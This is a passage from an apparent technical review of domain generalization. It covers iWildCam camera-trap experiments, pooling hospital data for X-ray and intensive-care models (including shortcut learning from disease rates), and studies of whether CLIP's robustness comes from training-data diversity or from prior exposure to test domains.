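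Training on extra iWildCam cameras produced a large gain, to 54.6 ID and 44.0 OOD. But the CLIP model that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on the original cameras, without pasted animals, scored nearly the same, at 55.6 and 43.5. We therefore can't tell from these scores alone whether a model improved because of more domains. Targeted augmentation did increase effective robustness, while generic augmentation only moved models along the line relating ID and OOD scores.

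Two papers from 2025 argue that these trends are falsely reassuring. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the trends appear because many benchmarks lack the kind of shift they are meant to test, in which relying on a spurious correlation does harm. They say this also explains why ERM so often performs best. If they are right, such benchmarks can show whether training on more domains raises accuracy, but not whether it does so by reducing the model's reliance on harmful correlations.

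In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a trend can result from averaging over very different test examples. They used a method called OODSelect to search several common benchmarks and found groups of related examples for which the trend did not hold.

The two-feature model shows how this can happen. When the cue holds at 90% of cameras, average accuracy at new cameras barely changes during training, but accuracy at the 10% where the cue is reversed falls by almost 18 points. A benchmark that reports only the average would not show this drop.

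Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. A linear trend between the two therefore depends on the dataset and models, and can't be assumed to hold for a new hospital or camera.

### A protocol for a fair test

The labeled photographs from the extra iWildCam cameras make a much better experiment possible. Together with the original training cameras, there are up to 3,458 cameras to choose from. A researcher could build the following training sets:

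| Cameras | Photographs per camera | Total photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 80 | 3,200 |
| 160 | 20 | 3,200 |
| 640 | 5 | 3,200 |
| 160 | 80 | 12,800 |
| 640 | 20 | 12,800 |

The first four sets differ in the number of cameras but have the same total size. The last two repeat the 160-camera and 640-camera sets with four times as many photographs, to test how much quantity matters and whether its effect depends on the number of cameras.

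The sets should be nested, so that the 40 cameras include the first 10, the 160 include those 40, and so on. Every model then trains on the first ten cameras, so new photographs from those ten can serve as the same ID test for all models. As in the MRI experiment proposed earlier, the researcher should repeat the runs with different choices of domains, here at least five random orders of cameras, and with several random starting points for the network.

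With camera-trap data, every set should contain the same species in the same proportions, which probably means studying only a few common ones. Each photograph should come from a different burst, to avoid near-duplicates. Every camera, whichever set it is used in, should have enough usable photographs to qualify for the ten-camera set. Otherwise the sets with fewer cameras would consist of unusually busy ones. If too few cameras qualify, the total number of photographs has to be smaller.

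The test set should contain several hundred cameras, with a separate group for choosing training settings and checkpoints. Each size of training set should get the same amount of tuning, because a model trained on ten cameras may need more regularization than one trained on 640. Accuracy should be averaged over cameras, not photographs, and confidence intervals should come from resampling cameras. If the difference between two models varies from camera to camera with a standard deviation of 15 points, 400 test cameras would give a standard error of 0.75 points, which is enough to detect a difference of about 2 points, ignoring variation between training runs.

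The researcher should record ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch and continue long after ID accuracy has leveled off. An epoch has the same number of updates in each of the first four sets, so their curves are directly comparable. The results should include both average accuracy and accuracy at the worst tenth of test cameras. Those cameras should be chosen using half of each camera's photographs and measured on the other half, so that bad luck doesn't decide which ones count as worst. If backgrounds mislead the model at only a few cameras, a benefit from more domains should be easiest to see in this worst tenth.

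A second experiment could keep the number of cameras at 40 and the total at 3,200, and compare training on cameras from one habitat with training on cameras from several. Some of the test cameras should be in habitats that neither training set covers. Otherwise the varied set could give higher accuracy just because it covers more of the test habitats.

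## Hospital data: when pooling sites helps and when it hurts

Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and how they record diagnoses. Researchers have often added hospitals' data to a training set one hospital at a time. Some test the model at a hospital that supplied no training data, which measures OOD accuracy. Others start with a hospital that already has training data and test whether adding another hospital's records improves the model's accuracy there. Adding a hospital's data can raise accuracy in one of these tests and lower it in the other.

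### Pneumonia and the hospital's disease rate

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's patient care network only for testing. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The scores below are AUROCs, which measure how well a model ranks patients with pneumonia above those without it.

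| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled network was about as good at each hospital as a network trained there alone. Its higher overall AUROC of 0.931 came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. Because most of the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUROC of 0.861 without using the images.

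A network can easily learn to identify the hospital an image came from. One trained by Zech and colleagues was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal markers that technicians place on patients, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Even one hospital can contain several domains. Another network perfectly separated images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department. The two departments used different makes of scanner, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients.

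The pooled network also scored highest in Indiana. This is weak evidence for pooling, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the pooled network had more training data.

To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues also built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. All four unbalanced sets led to higher scores than the balanced set at the training hospitals and lower scores in Indiana. The fall in Indiana is less certain than the rise at the training hospitals, again because Indiana had so few cases.

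### An example with disease rates of 10% and 50%

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 100 patients at A and 500 at B are sick. A classifier that recognizes only the hospital can rank everyone at B above everyone at A. Hospital B has 500 of the 600 sick patients and 500 of the 1,400 healthy ones, so the AUROC is

$$\frac12 + \frac12\left(\frac{500}{600} - \frac{500}{1400}\right) = 0.74.$$

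Now suppose 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals have a shadow on the lung. A shadow then multiplies the odds of disease by four. At B, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. At A, they rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of only 31%. A classifier that uses both the shadow and the hospital, and calls a patient sick when the probability of disease is above 50%, will therefore call everyone at A healthy.

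For worst-group accuracy in the next table, the four groups are the sick and the healthy at each hospital.

| Classifier uses | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | AUROC, both hospitals together | AUROC within each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 70% | 0% | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Shadow only | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hospital and shadow | 85% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

ERM selects the last classifier because it has the lowest average loss, but that classifier misses every sick patient at hospital A. As in the pneumonia study, the classifier's AUROC is higher on the combined test set than within either hospital.

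A classifier trained only on B would predict from the shadow and get 80% in every group. Adding A's data can therefore reduce worst-group accuracy from 80% to zero, even when A is one of the test hospitals. The classifier trained on both hospitals still ranks A's patients as well as before, so a lower cutoff at A would fix the problem. At a new hospital, nobody can choose that cutoff without some idea of the local disease rate.

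### Adding a second hospital's X-rays

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for this effect in four public chest X-ray collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each. They made 108 comparisons, one for each of nine labels in every ordered pair of collections. In each comparison, they trained one network on the first hospital's data and another on data from both hospitals, then tested both networks on new patients from the two hospitals.

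The test favors joint training, because the added data come from one of the test hospitals. Even so, adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 cases (43%). When Compton and colleagues cut the joint training set to the size of the original one, the share of cases with lower accuracy rose to 51%, so part of the benefit of adding a second hospital came from having more images.

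To check whether the networks were using the hospital's identity as a shortcut, the researchers divided the test patients by whether that shortcut would classify them correctly. It would do so for sick patients at the hospital with the higher disease rate and healthy patients at the other. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for these patients and fell for the rest. This is good evidence that the networks used the shortcut, because learning more about the disease itself should not lower accuracy for any group.

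Worst-group accuracy was low throughout, with a median of 0.36 for an enlarged heart and 0.16 for pneumonia. Some of the harm may come from the cutoff, as in the example, rather than from lost information about the disease. Compton and colleagues did not test the joint networks' accuracy at a third hospital, so the 43% is not an estimate of how often pooling lowers OOD accuracy.

### Balancing the disease rates

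In the example, we could discard 800 of A's 900 healthy patients, which would leave a disease rate of 50% at both hospitals. Knowing the hospital would then not help predict the disease, so the classifier would rely on the shadow. But the training set would shrink from 2,000 images to 1,200.

Compton and colleagues balanced their data in this way. Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt. But the balanced mixture beat training on the first hospital alone in only 33 of the 47, so in the other 14, adding the second hospital's data still did not help.

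Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data. When the size of the training set was held fixed, accuracy fell in 16% of all cases instead of 27%. Giving the surplus healthy patients less weight would keep all the data, but Compton and colleagues did not try this.

Balancing may also hurt for reasons other than the data it discards. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result that it can fail when an image does not perfectly identify its hospital. Balancing makes the hospital and the disease unrelated overall, but they can still be related among images that look alike. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and networks trained on that label also carried the least information about the hospital. This fits the theory, but a single label is weak evidence.

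### Intensive-care records from several sources

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, combined 334,812 intensive-care stays from four sources: three single hospitals, in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Boston, and eICU, a database covering 208 US hospitals. They trained networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. The table gives AUROCs for one of their three types of network, averaged over the four sources, each used as a test set.

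| Training data | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other source, on average | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Best single other source | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| All three other sources | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The test source's own data | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Pooling beat the average single source on every task. Compared with the best single source, the pooled network did better on all four test sets for sepsis, on two for death and on none for kidney injury. Across all three types of network, pooling did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons on kidney injury, even though it used more data.

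Source weighting may explain some of these losses. This version of ERM weights each source equally, whatever its size, so when an American source was the test set, the two European hospitals supplied two thirds of the training loss. Models trained on European data alone predicted kidney injury in the American sources with AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.77.

For sepsis, pooling helped more when the training data included the test hospital's own. At the Dutch hospital, which had only 764 cases, the AUROC for sepsis rose from 0.75 with only its own data to 0.81 with all four sources. For kidney injury, adding the other sources gave no gain on average.

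Studies within eICU have been more favorable to pooling. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) found that a model trained across eICU hospitals transferred well to others, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's data. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021), training on three other regions predicted deaths in the American South with an AUROC of 0.879, against 0.852 for training on the South's own patients. The other regions together had more patients than the South, which may explain the difference.

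Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with this many training hospitals, nearly every new hospital resembles at least one of them. If so, the benefit comes from coverage, as it seemed to in the MRI experiments.

Some outcomes depend so much on local practice that training on more hospitals doesn't solve the problem. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (2024) tested models, trained on data from many institutions, that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. They did well on independent data from many institutions but much worse at one hospital, where models trained locally with the same method did well. The study's explanation is that a move to intensive care depends partly on free beds, staffing and local protocols. If two hospitals would send the same child to different wards, no model based only on the child's condition can be right at both.

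### Choosing which hospitals to add

A hospital that wants a better model for its own patients can choose which other hospitals' data to add. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this choice in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using twelve eICU hospitals with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients each. The models used the first 24 hours of data to predict death. The effect on AUROC of adding one hospital's patients to another's ranged from a small loss to a large gain. For example, data from hospital 443 raised AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

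Their rule is to add data from the hospitals whose patients are hardest to tell apart from the target hospital's. For each candidate hospital, they train a simple classifier to distinguish its patients from the target's. They then run the classifier on the candidate's patients and average its predicted probability that each one came from the candidate. The average is near 0.5 when the two groups look alike and near 1 when they are easy to separate. The rule works about as well without outcome labels, so a hospital could use it before labeling its records.

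One test of the rule used logistic regression on hospital 199. The hospital's own data gave an AUROC of 0.842. Adding the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of all the other hospitals, with the same total number of patients, left it at 0.842. In this size-matched comparison, three similar hospitals were more useful than a wider selection. This is evidence against diversity when the target hospital is known, but only weak evidence about models meant for unseen hospitals.

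The evidence for the rule is modest. The score had a correlation of only −0.30 with how well a hospital's data transferred, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Death rates were mostly 5% to 10%, so a typical test set contained only 20 to 40 deaths, too few to put much weight on a difference of 0.013. Results for patient subgroups were inconsistent. Adding the closest hospitals raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199.

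### When outside data stop helping

The same outside source can help in small amounts and hurt in large ones. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, show this with a problem simple enough to solve exactly, which is easy to restate in terms of hospitals. Suppose a hospital has $n$ patients, half of them sick, and a blood test that tends to read higher in the sick. A classifier sets its cutoff midway between the average readings of the two groups. At an outside hospital, every reading is higher by $\Delta$, measured in standard deviations of the test. If we pool the $n$ local patients with $m$ outside ones, the cutoff has an average squared error of

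$$\frac{1}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2.$$

The first term is the error from a limited sample, which shrinks as patients are added. The second is the bias from the outside hospital's higher readings, which grows. The next table uses $n = 100$ and $\Delta = 0.16$, one of the cases De Silva and colleagues plot.

| Outside patients | Sampling error | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
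| 25 | 0.0080 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 |
| 64 | 0.0061 | 0.0039 | 0.0100 |
| 200 | 0.0033 | 0.0114 | 0.0147 |

The error is lowest with about a quarter as many outside patients as local ones, and with more than 64 outside patients the cutoff is worse than with none. The practical effect in this example is tiny, since the classifier gets about 31% of patients wrong however many outside patients are included.

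The formula also shows why outside data matter most to hospitals with few patients. If a hospital has 25 patients of its own, adding outside patients never makes the cutoff worse than using local patients alone, however many it adds. If it has 1,000, the best number to add is about 20, which reduces the squared error by only 1%.

De Silva and colleagues found similar curves when they trained neural networks on ordinary images. In one experiment, the target task was to tell birds from cats with 100 training images, and the outside data were rotated pictures of the same animals. Adding slightly rotated pictures kept reducing the error. With rotations of 60 or 135 degrees, the error fell and then rose as more pictures were added. Some real shifts caused no rise. For example, adding ImageNet pictures kept reducing error on CIFAR-10.

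When De Silva and colleagues identified the outside examples so that the training procedure could give them less weight, error on the target fell steadily as they added outside data. A hospital building a model for itself can do the same because it knows which patients are its own, but a developer building for unknown hospitals has no target data to favor.

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. The study predicted death, long stays and readmission at a university hospital in Dresden, using models trained on 250 to 16,000 local samples, with and without MIMIC-IV, a database of 94,458 records from Boston. The Boston data helped when local data were very scarce, but with enough local data, models trained only on Dresden data generally did better. Simpler models also transferred between the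 two hospitals better than complex ones.

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) describes a tool in use at three Dutch hospitals, each with a model built from its own records. The paper notes that training a separate model for each hospital is slow and expensive, and that hospitals with little data may struggle to do it.

### Specialized methods in clinical tests

Methods designed for new domains have done no better against ERM in medicine than on general benchmarks. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared five of them with ERM on three tasks and four test sources. Group DRO was significantly better than ERM in 2 of the 12 experiments and never significantly worse. VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between sources, raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 at the Swiss hospital but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 in eICU.

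Zhang and colleagues trained networks with seven specialized methods on two American X-ray collections, then tested them on PadChest, a collection from outside the United States. For pneumonia, ERM scored 0.718 and the best method, CORAL, scored 0.756, while a network trained on PadChest itself scored 0.841. When the networks predicted eight labels at once, ERM scored highest, at 0.862.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also tested domain diversity. They altered each intensive-care patient's recorded weight by an amount that depended partly on whether the patient died. They varied the strength of this artificial cue among the three training regions and reversed its direction in the test region. When they made the cue's strength differ more among the training regions, without changing its average or the number of patients, ERM's AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.56. When the average strength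 was twice as large, the same change raised it only from 0.21 to 0.24.

The two-feature model predicts this, since variation between domains weakens a cue, but a cue that is strong on average is still used. Even the better of these results was far below the 0.88 that ERM scored without the artificial cue. Some specialized methods outperformed ERM here, but only by a limited amount.

Adding a second collection of brain scans to the training data can also help or hurt. *How Reliable Are Out-of-Distribution Generalization Methods for Medical Image Segmentation?* (Sanner, González and Mukhopadhyay, 2021) tests networks that outline the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, on three collections of MRI scans. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with an expert's outline. A network trained on HarP, which contains older adults with and without Alzheimer's disease, scored 76.5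 on Decath, which includes people with schizophrenia. Adding Dryad, a set of healthy young adults, to the training data lowered the score to 65.6 and made it vary widely between training runs. When the networks were tested on Dryad, adding Decath to HarP raised the score slightly, from 80.0 to 81.2. VREx was always at least about as good as ordinary training, but no method was reliable in every setting.

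### Which additions help

Differences in disease rates are the clearest warning sign in the X-ray data. Compton and colleagues found that, for most diseases, an added hospital did more harm the lower its disease rate was relative to the first hospital's. The worked example shows why it matters which hospital is added. When A is added to B, the classifier can do well on A's patients by calling everyone healthy. A classifier trained only on A already calls everyone healthy, so adding B cannot lower its accuracy on its worst group.

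Similar disease rates don't guarantee that pooling will work well, though. In the intensive-care study, pooling did best on sepsis, whose rates ranged only from 4% to 7%. But it did better on death than on kidney injury, even though death rates varied proportionally more between the sources.

Whether a model can recognize the site also matters, but with X-rays it nearly always can. Compton and colleagues trained a network on only the central 8-by-8-pixel patch of each image, and it still identified which of four hospitals the image came from 73% of the time. Cropping out text and metal markers is therefore unlikely to hide the site. How much a model gains from knowing the site varies more. Adding a hospital almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see, but often hurt their detection of pneumonia, which is harder to see. Where a site difference is simple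 to alter, as with the stain colors in Camelyon17, randomizing it can work better than adding hospitals.

When the target hospital is known, similarity to it is the most useful guide to which data to add, although Shen and colleagues' score predicts the effect of an addition only loosely. When the target is unknown, developers can leave out whole hospitals in turn, train with and without the candidate data, and compare results for sick and healthy patients separately. Johnson and colleagues found that cross-validation over many distinct hospitals gave a reasonable estimate of performance at new ones. Scores from the training hospitals are a less reliable guide. Sanner and colleagues trained two networks by the same method on different parts of the same data. The networks scored within one point of each other on familiar collections, but on the new collection one scored 78.9 and the other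 59.9.

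## Pretraining on web data: diversity or prior exposure to the test domain

Image collections gathered from the web draw on so many sites that nobody can list their domains. Models pretrained on these collections often lose less accuracy on new domains than models trained on one curated dataset. One explanation is that training on so many domains teaches features that work almost anywhere. Another is that the pretraining data already contains the test domain, in which case the test doesn't measure out-of-distribution accuracy. Both would lead to a high score, so testing only the finished model can't distinguish between them.

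### CLIP and its training data

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains an image network and a text network together on captioned images from the web, so that each image's representation is closer to its own caption's than to those of other captions. It classifies a photograph by picking the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", is closest to the image, so it needs no training on the classes themselves.

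ImageNetV2 is a second set of test images collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's. Most models trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet's own test set, while the original CLIP models score about 6 points lower. CLIP did not train on ImageNet, so its ImageNet accuracy isn't strictly ID accuracy, but researchers use it as ID accuracy when they calculate CLIP's effective robustness, with ImageNet-trained models as the baseline.

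Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. CLIP differs from earlier classifiers in the size of its training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of text descriptions at test time, and the loss function. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained some networks on the images with this text and others on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of network followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP.

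In another experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that does produce robust models. They trained a network first on the images alone, then on class labels they found by searching the captions for class names. The search worked for only 11% of the images. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP trained on the same collection reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so captions were not necessary for most of the robustness.

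Rewording the class descriptions and training on ImageNet with similar loss functions explained little or none of it either. Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size, citing earlier work in which models trained on random subsets of a dataset stayed on the same trend. The remaining explanation was the kind of images in the training data.

They credit the greater diversity of CLIP's training images but did not vary diversity separately. YFCC and much of ImageNet both come from Flickr, so the number of websites probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The two collections could also differ in how people chose the images, or in how many images resemble the test sets. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

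### Mixing web sources

If variety alone were enough to make a model robust, training on several sources combined should make it more robust than training on any one of them. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six collections of captioned images: YFCC, Conceptual Captions, LAION (drawn from a general web crawl), and collections from Reddit, Shutterstock and Wikipedia. They trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each.

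No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while models trained on the Reddit collection were the most robust to unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Nguyen and colleagues then trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and compared this mixture with 15 million pairs from either source alone. The mixture's effective robustness fell between those of the two sources, and it moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's as the proportions changed. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same effective robustness as the 15-million-pair mixture.

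They prove a similar result for linear classifiers. For example, suppose texture identifies objects in photographs and outline identifies them in sketches. In source A, texture has a strength of 1 and outline a strength of 0.2. In source B, the strengths are 1 and 0.8. A classifier trained on equal parts of both learns the average strengths, 1 and 0.5. If the two tests are equally noisy, a classifier that gets 84% on photographs will get 58% on sketches after training on A, 79% after training on B, and 69% after training on the mixture. More data from the mixture raises both accuracies together, but the classifier has to reach almost 95% on photographs before it gets 79% on sketches.

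This result concerns effective robustness and doesn't show that mixing lowers OOD accuracy. A large mixture can be more accurate on sketches than a small amount of data from the best source. Mixing also protects someone who doesn't know which source suits the test domain, as it did for the activities in Oppelt and colleagues' study. But the result is evidence against the idea that a wider range of web sources is automatically better. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones.

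### Pretraining for camera traps

Most users fine-tune a pretrained model on their own data, which can erase some of its robustness. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked which properties of the pretraining data still matter after fine-tuning on iWildCam. iWildCam suits this question because networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a clearly higher trend on it than networks trained from scratch. The researchers changed one property of the pretraining data at a time, fine-tuned several types of network, and compared the resulting trend lines. The next table includes iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

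| Property | What they compared | Effect on robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | ImageNet and iNaturalist cut to as few as 5,000 images | Large: a clear gain remained at 25,000 images, but almost none at 5,000 |
| Label detail | 1,000 ImageNet classes merged into as few as 5 | Moderate: a slight loss at 232 classes and another at 17, but still a clear gain at 5 |
| Subject | Only animals or only objects, about 600,000 images each | Almost none |
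| Number of classes | Four times as many classes, or four times as many images of each | None |
| Variety within classes | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each class, with the same total | None |
| Natural source | ImageNet or iNaturalist, at equal size | Almost none |
| Synthetic images | 150,000 abstract fractals, or as many realistic images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Fractals helped much less than photographs; realistic images helped about as much |

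The quantity of pretraining data mattered most, but even a small amount helped. Pretraining on 25,000 images gave a clear gain, although that is only about a fifth of the number of camera-trap photographs used for fine-tuning. With around 1.2 million images, the realistic synthetic set did slightly worse than real photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that the generated images stop adding variety at that scale, because their objects tend to be centered and uncluttered.

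The finding that diversity had no effect is weaker evidence against training on more domains than it sounds, because these experiments varied the number of classes and subclasses, not the number of domains. Photographs of four kinds of bird may cover the same range of cameras, lighting and backgrounds as photographs of twelve. Even the least varied version of ImageNet in the subclass experiment had 64 kinds of object. Ramanujan and colleagues suspect that variety stops helping once a dataset has enough of it. Their results are consistent with this but do not establish it.

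The importance of quantity here is compatible with the finding that random subsets of a dataset stay on the same trend, because that finding is about data for the task itself, whereas here only the pretraining set shrank. The effect of quantity also appears to level off. CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million image-text pairs scored higher on iWildCam than networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but they fell on the same trend, so their OOD scores were no better than their ID scores would predict. In a separate experiment without fine-tuning, increasing CLIP's training set from 10 million to 100 million pairs did not noticeably change its effective robustness on two shifted versions of ImageNet.

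These conclusions may not carry over to other tasks. When Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned on one DomainNet style and tested on another, pretraining on ImageNet raised the trend for very few pairs of styles. In the clearest case, from infographics to sketches, merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 removed nearly all of the gain, so label detail mattered much more than it did on iWildCam.

### Removing drawings from a web dataset

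*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested the exposure explanation directly by removing a whole domain from the training data. The study divided images mainly by texture. Images that kept fine texture, mostly photographs, counted as natural, while those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, counted as *renditions*.

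They labeled 19,000 images from LAION by hand and used most of them to train classifiers. They set the classifiers to be cautious, so that about 98% of the images assigned to each category in a validation set belonged there. From 200 million images, the classifiers picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and the many ambiguous images were set aside. They also cleaned the test sets, because some supposed collections of artwork contained photographs. For example, about 10% of a sample of DomainNet's "paintings" were natural images.

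They then trained the same CLIP network from scratch on four datasets of 57 million images each. The scores are average accuracies on the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Natural-image tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
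| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them, but its accuracy on natural images did not fall. The loss was similar at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs seems unlikely to close the gap. The effective robustness on renditions of the model trained only on natural images was also much closer to that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

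The filtered model still did far better than guessing, which would be right less than 1% of the time on these tests. So CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs. But part of the 17.8% could come from imperfect filtering, since a 2% error rate would leave about a million non-photographs among the 57 million images.

Some of the drop might have other causes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the objects in their datasets, so removing renditions may also have removed most examples of things people draw more often than they photograph. The natural-only set also lacks ambiguous images, such as photographs with large drawn elements, which the random sample includes. Their absence can't explain the whole difference, though, because the two sets with added renditions also lacked them and scored at least as well as the random sample.

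On three test sets of natural images, however, including one with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, the natural-only model was as robust, relative to its ImageNet accuracy, as models trained on the unfiltered collection. Exposure to drawings therefore does not explain CLIP's advantage on those tests. The advantage might come from the diversity of its training photographs, or from photographs that already show unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the filter left both the diversity and those photographs in place.

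### Mixing photographs and renditions

A small share of renditions provided most of the benefit. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Replacing another 3 million added only 1.3 points. The random sample, which the classifiers estimated to contain between about 4.5 and 8 million renditions, scored nearly as well.

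Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained on mixtures in other proportions, keeping the total fixed. The paper is inconsistent about which proportion was best overall. Its text recommends one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption gives one to three renditions per natural image. A one-to-one mixture fits both ranges. Either way, training on a mixture worked better across the two domains than training on either one alone.

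In another series, they kept the number of photographs fixed and added more and more renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Photographs may teach a model what objects look like in general, so that it needs fewer drawings to learn how artists depict them. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, though the gain soon leveled off.

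This is more favorable to mixing than the result in *Quality Not Quantity*, but the two are compatible. YFCC and LAION are both broad collections, and one was better suited to the test sets, so mixing diluted the better source. In contrast, a collection of photographs lacks what a test on drawings requires, and vice versa. Including both helps a lot when a model has to handle both domains, even if a single-domain model remains slightly better at its own domain.

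### What filtering can show

Comparing finished models can't separate the effect of exposure from that of diversity. The original CLIP and a typical ImageNet classifier differ in the content and number of their training images, the form of the labels and the loss function. OpenAI also kept CLIP's training data private, so outsiders can't check how much of it resembles a given test. By filtering a training set, researchers can train the same network in the same way on the same number of images, with and without one kind of image, and measure how much accuracy depends on that kind.

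The answer depends on what the filter removes. In 2023, several of the same researchers removed images that were nearly identical to test images, and CLIP still did well, which seemed to show that exposure was not important. But the newer classifiers found that at least 6.4% of the images left in one of those filtered datasets, about 12 million, were clearly renditions. The earlier filter had left in millions of drawings in the same styles as the test images.

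Filtering also leaves the question open for renditions, because the 23-point gain from adding drawings to a set of photographs could come from either of two effects. The drawings show the model images like those in the test, and they also make texture a less reliable cue. Adding more photographs would not make texture less reliable if texture predicts the object equally well in all of them, like a cue with the same sign at every camera.

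A more selective filter could separate the effect of diversity from that of prior exposure. Researchers could remove only sketches from the training data, keeping paintings, cartoons and clip art, and then test the model on sketches. They would compare it with a model trained on the same number of images including sketches, and with one trained only on photographs. If the other styles make texture unreliable enough for the model to learn shapes, its accuracy should stay close to that of the model trained with sketches. If accuracy depends on seeing sketches during training, it should fall most of the way to the photograph-only model's level. Repeating the test with each style would show whether the result depends on how similar the remaining styles are to the one removed.

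### DomainBed images that CLIP already recognizes

Pretraining also affects what we can conclude from benchmarks of domain generalization methods, since many of these methods now start from CLIP. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, divided the test images in five DomainBed datasets by how well CLIP matched each one with its correct label before any fine-tuning. They measured this by the cosine similarity between the representation of the image and that of a phrase naming its class, which is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction.

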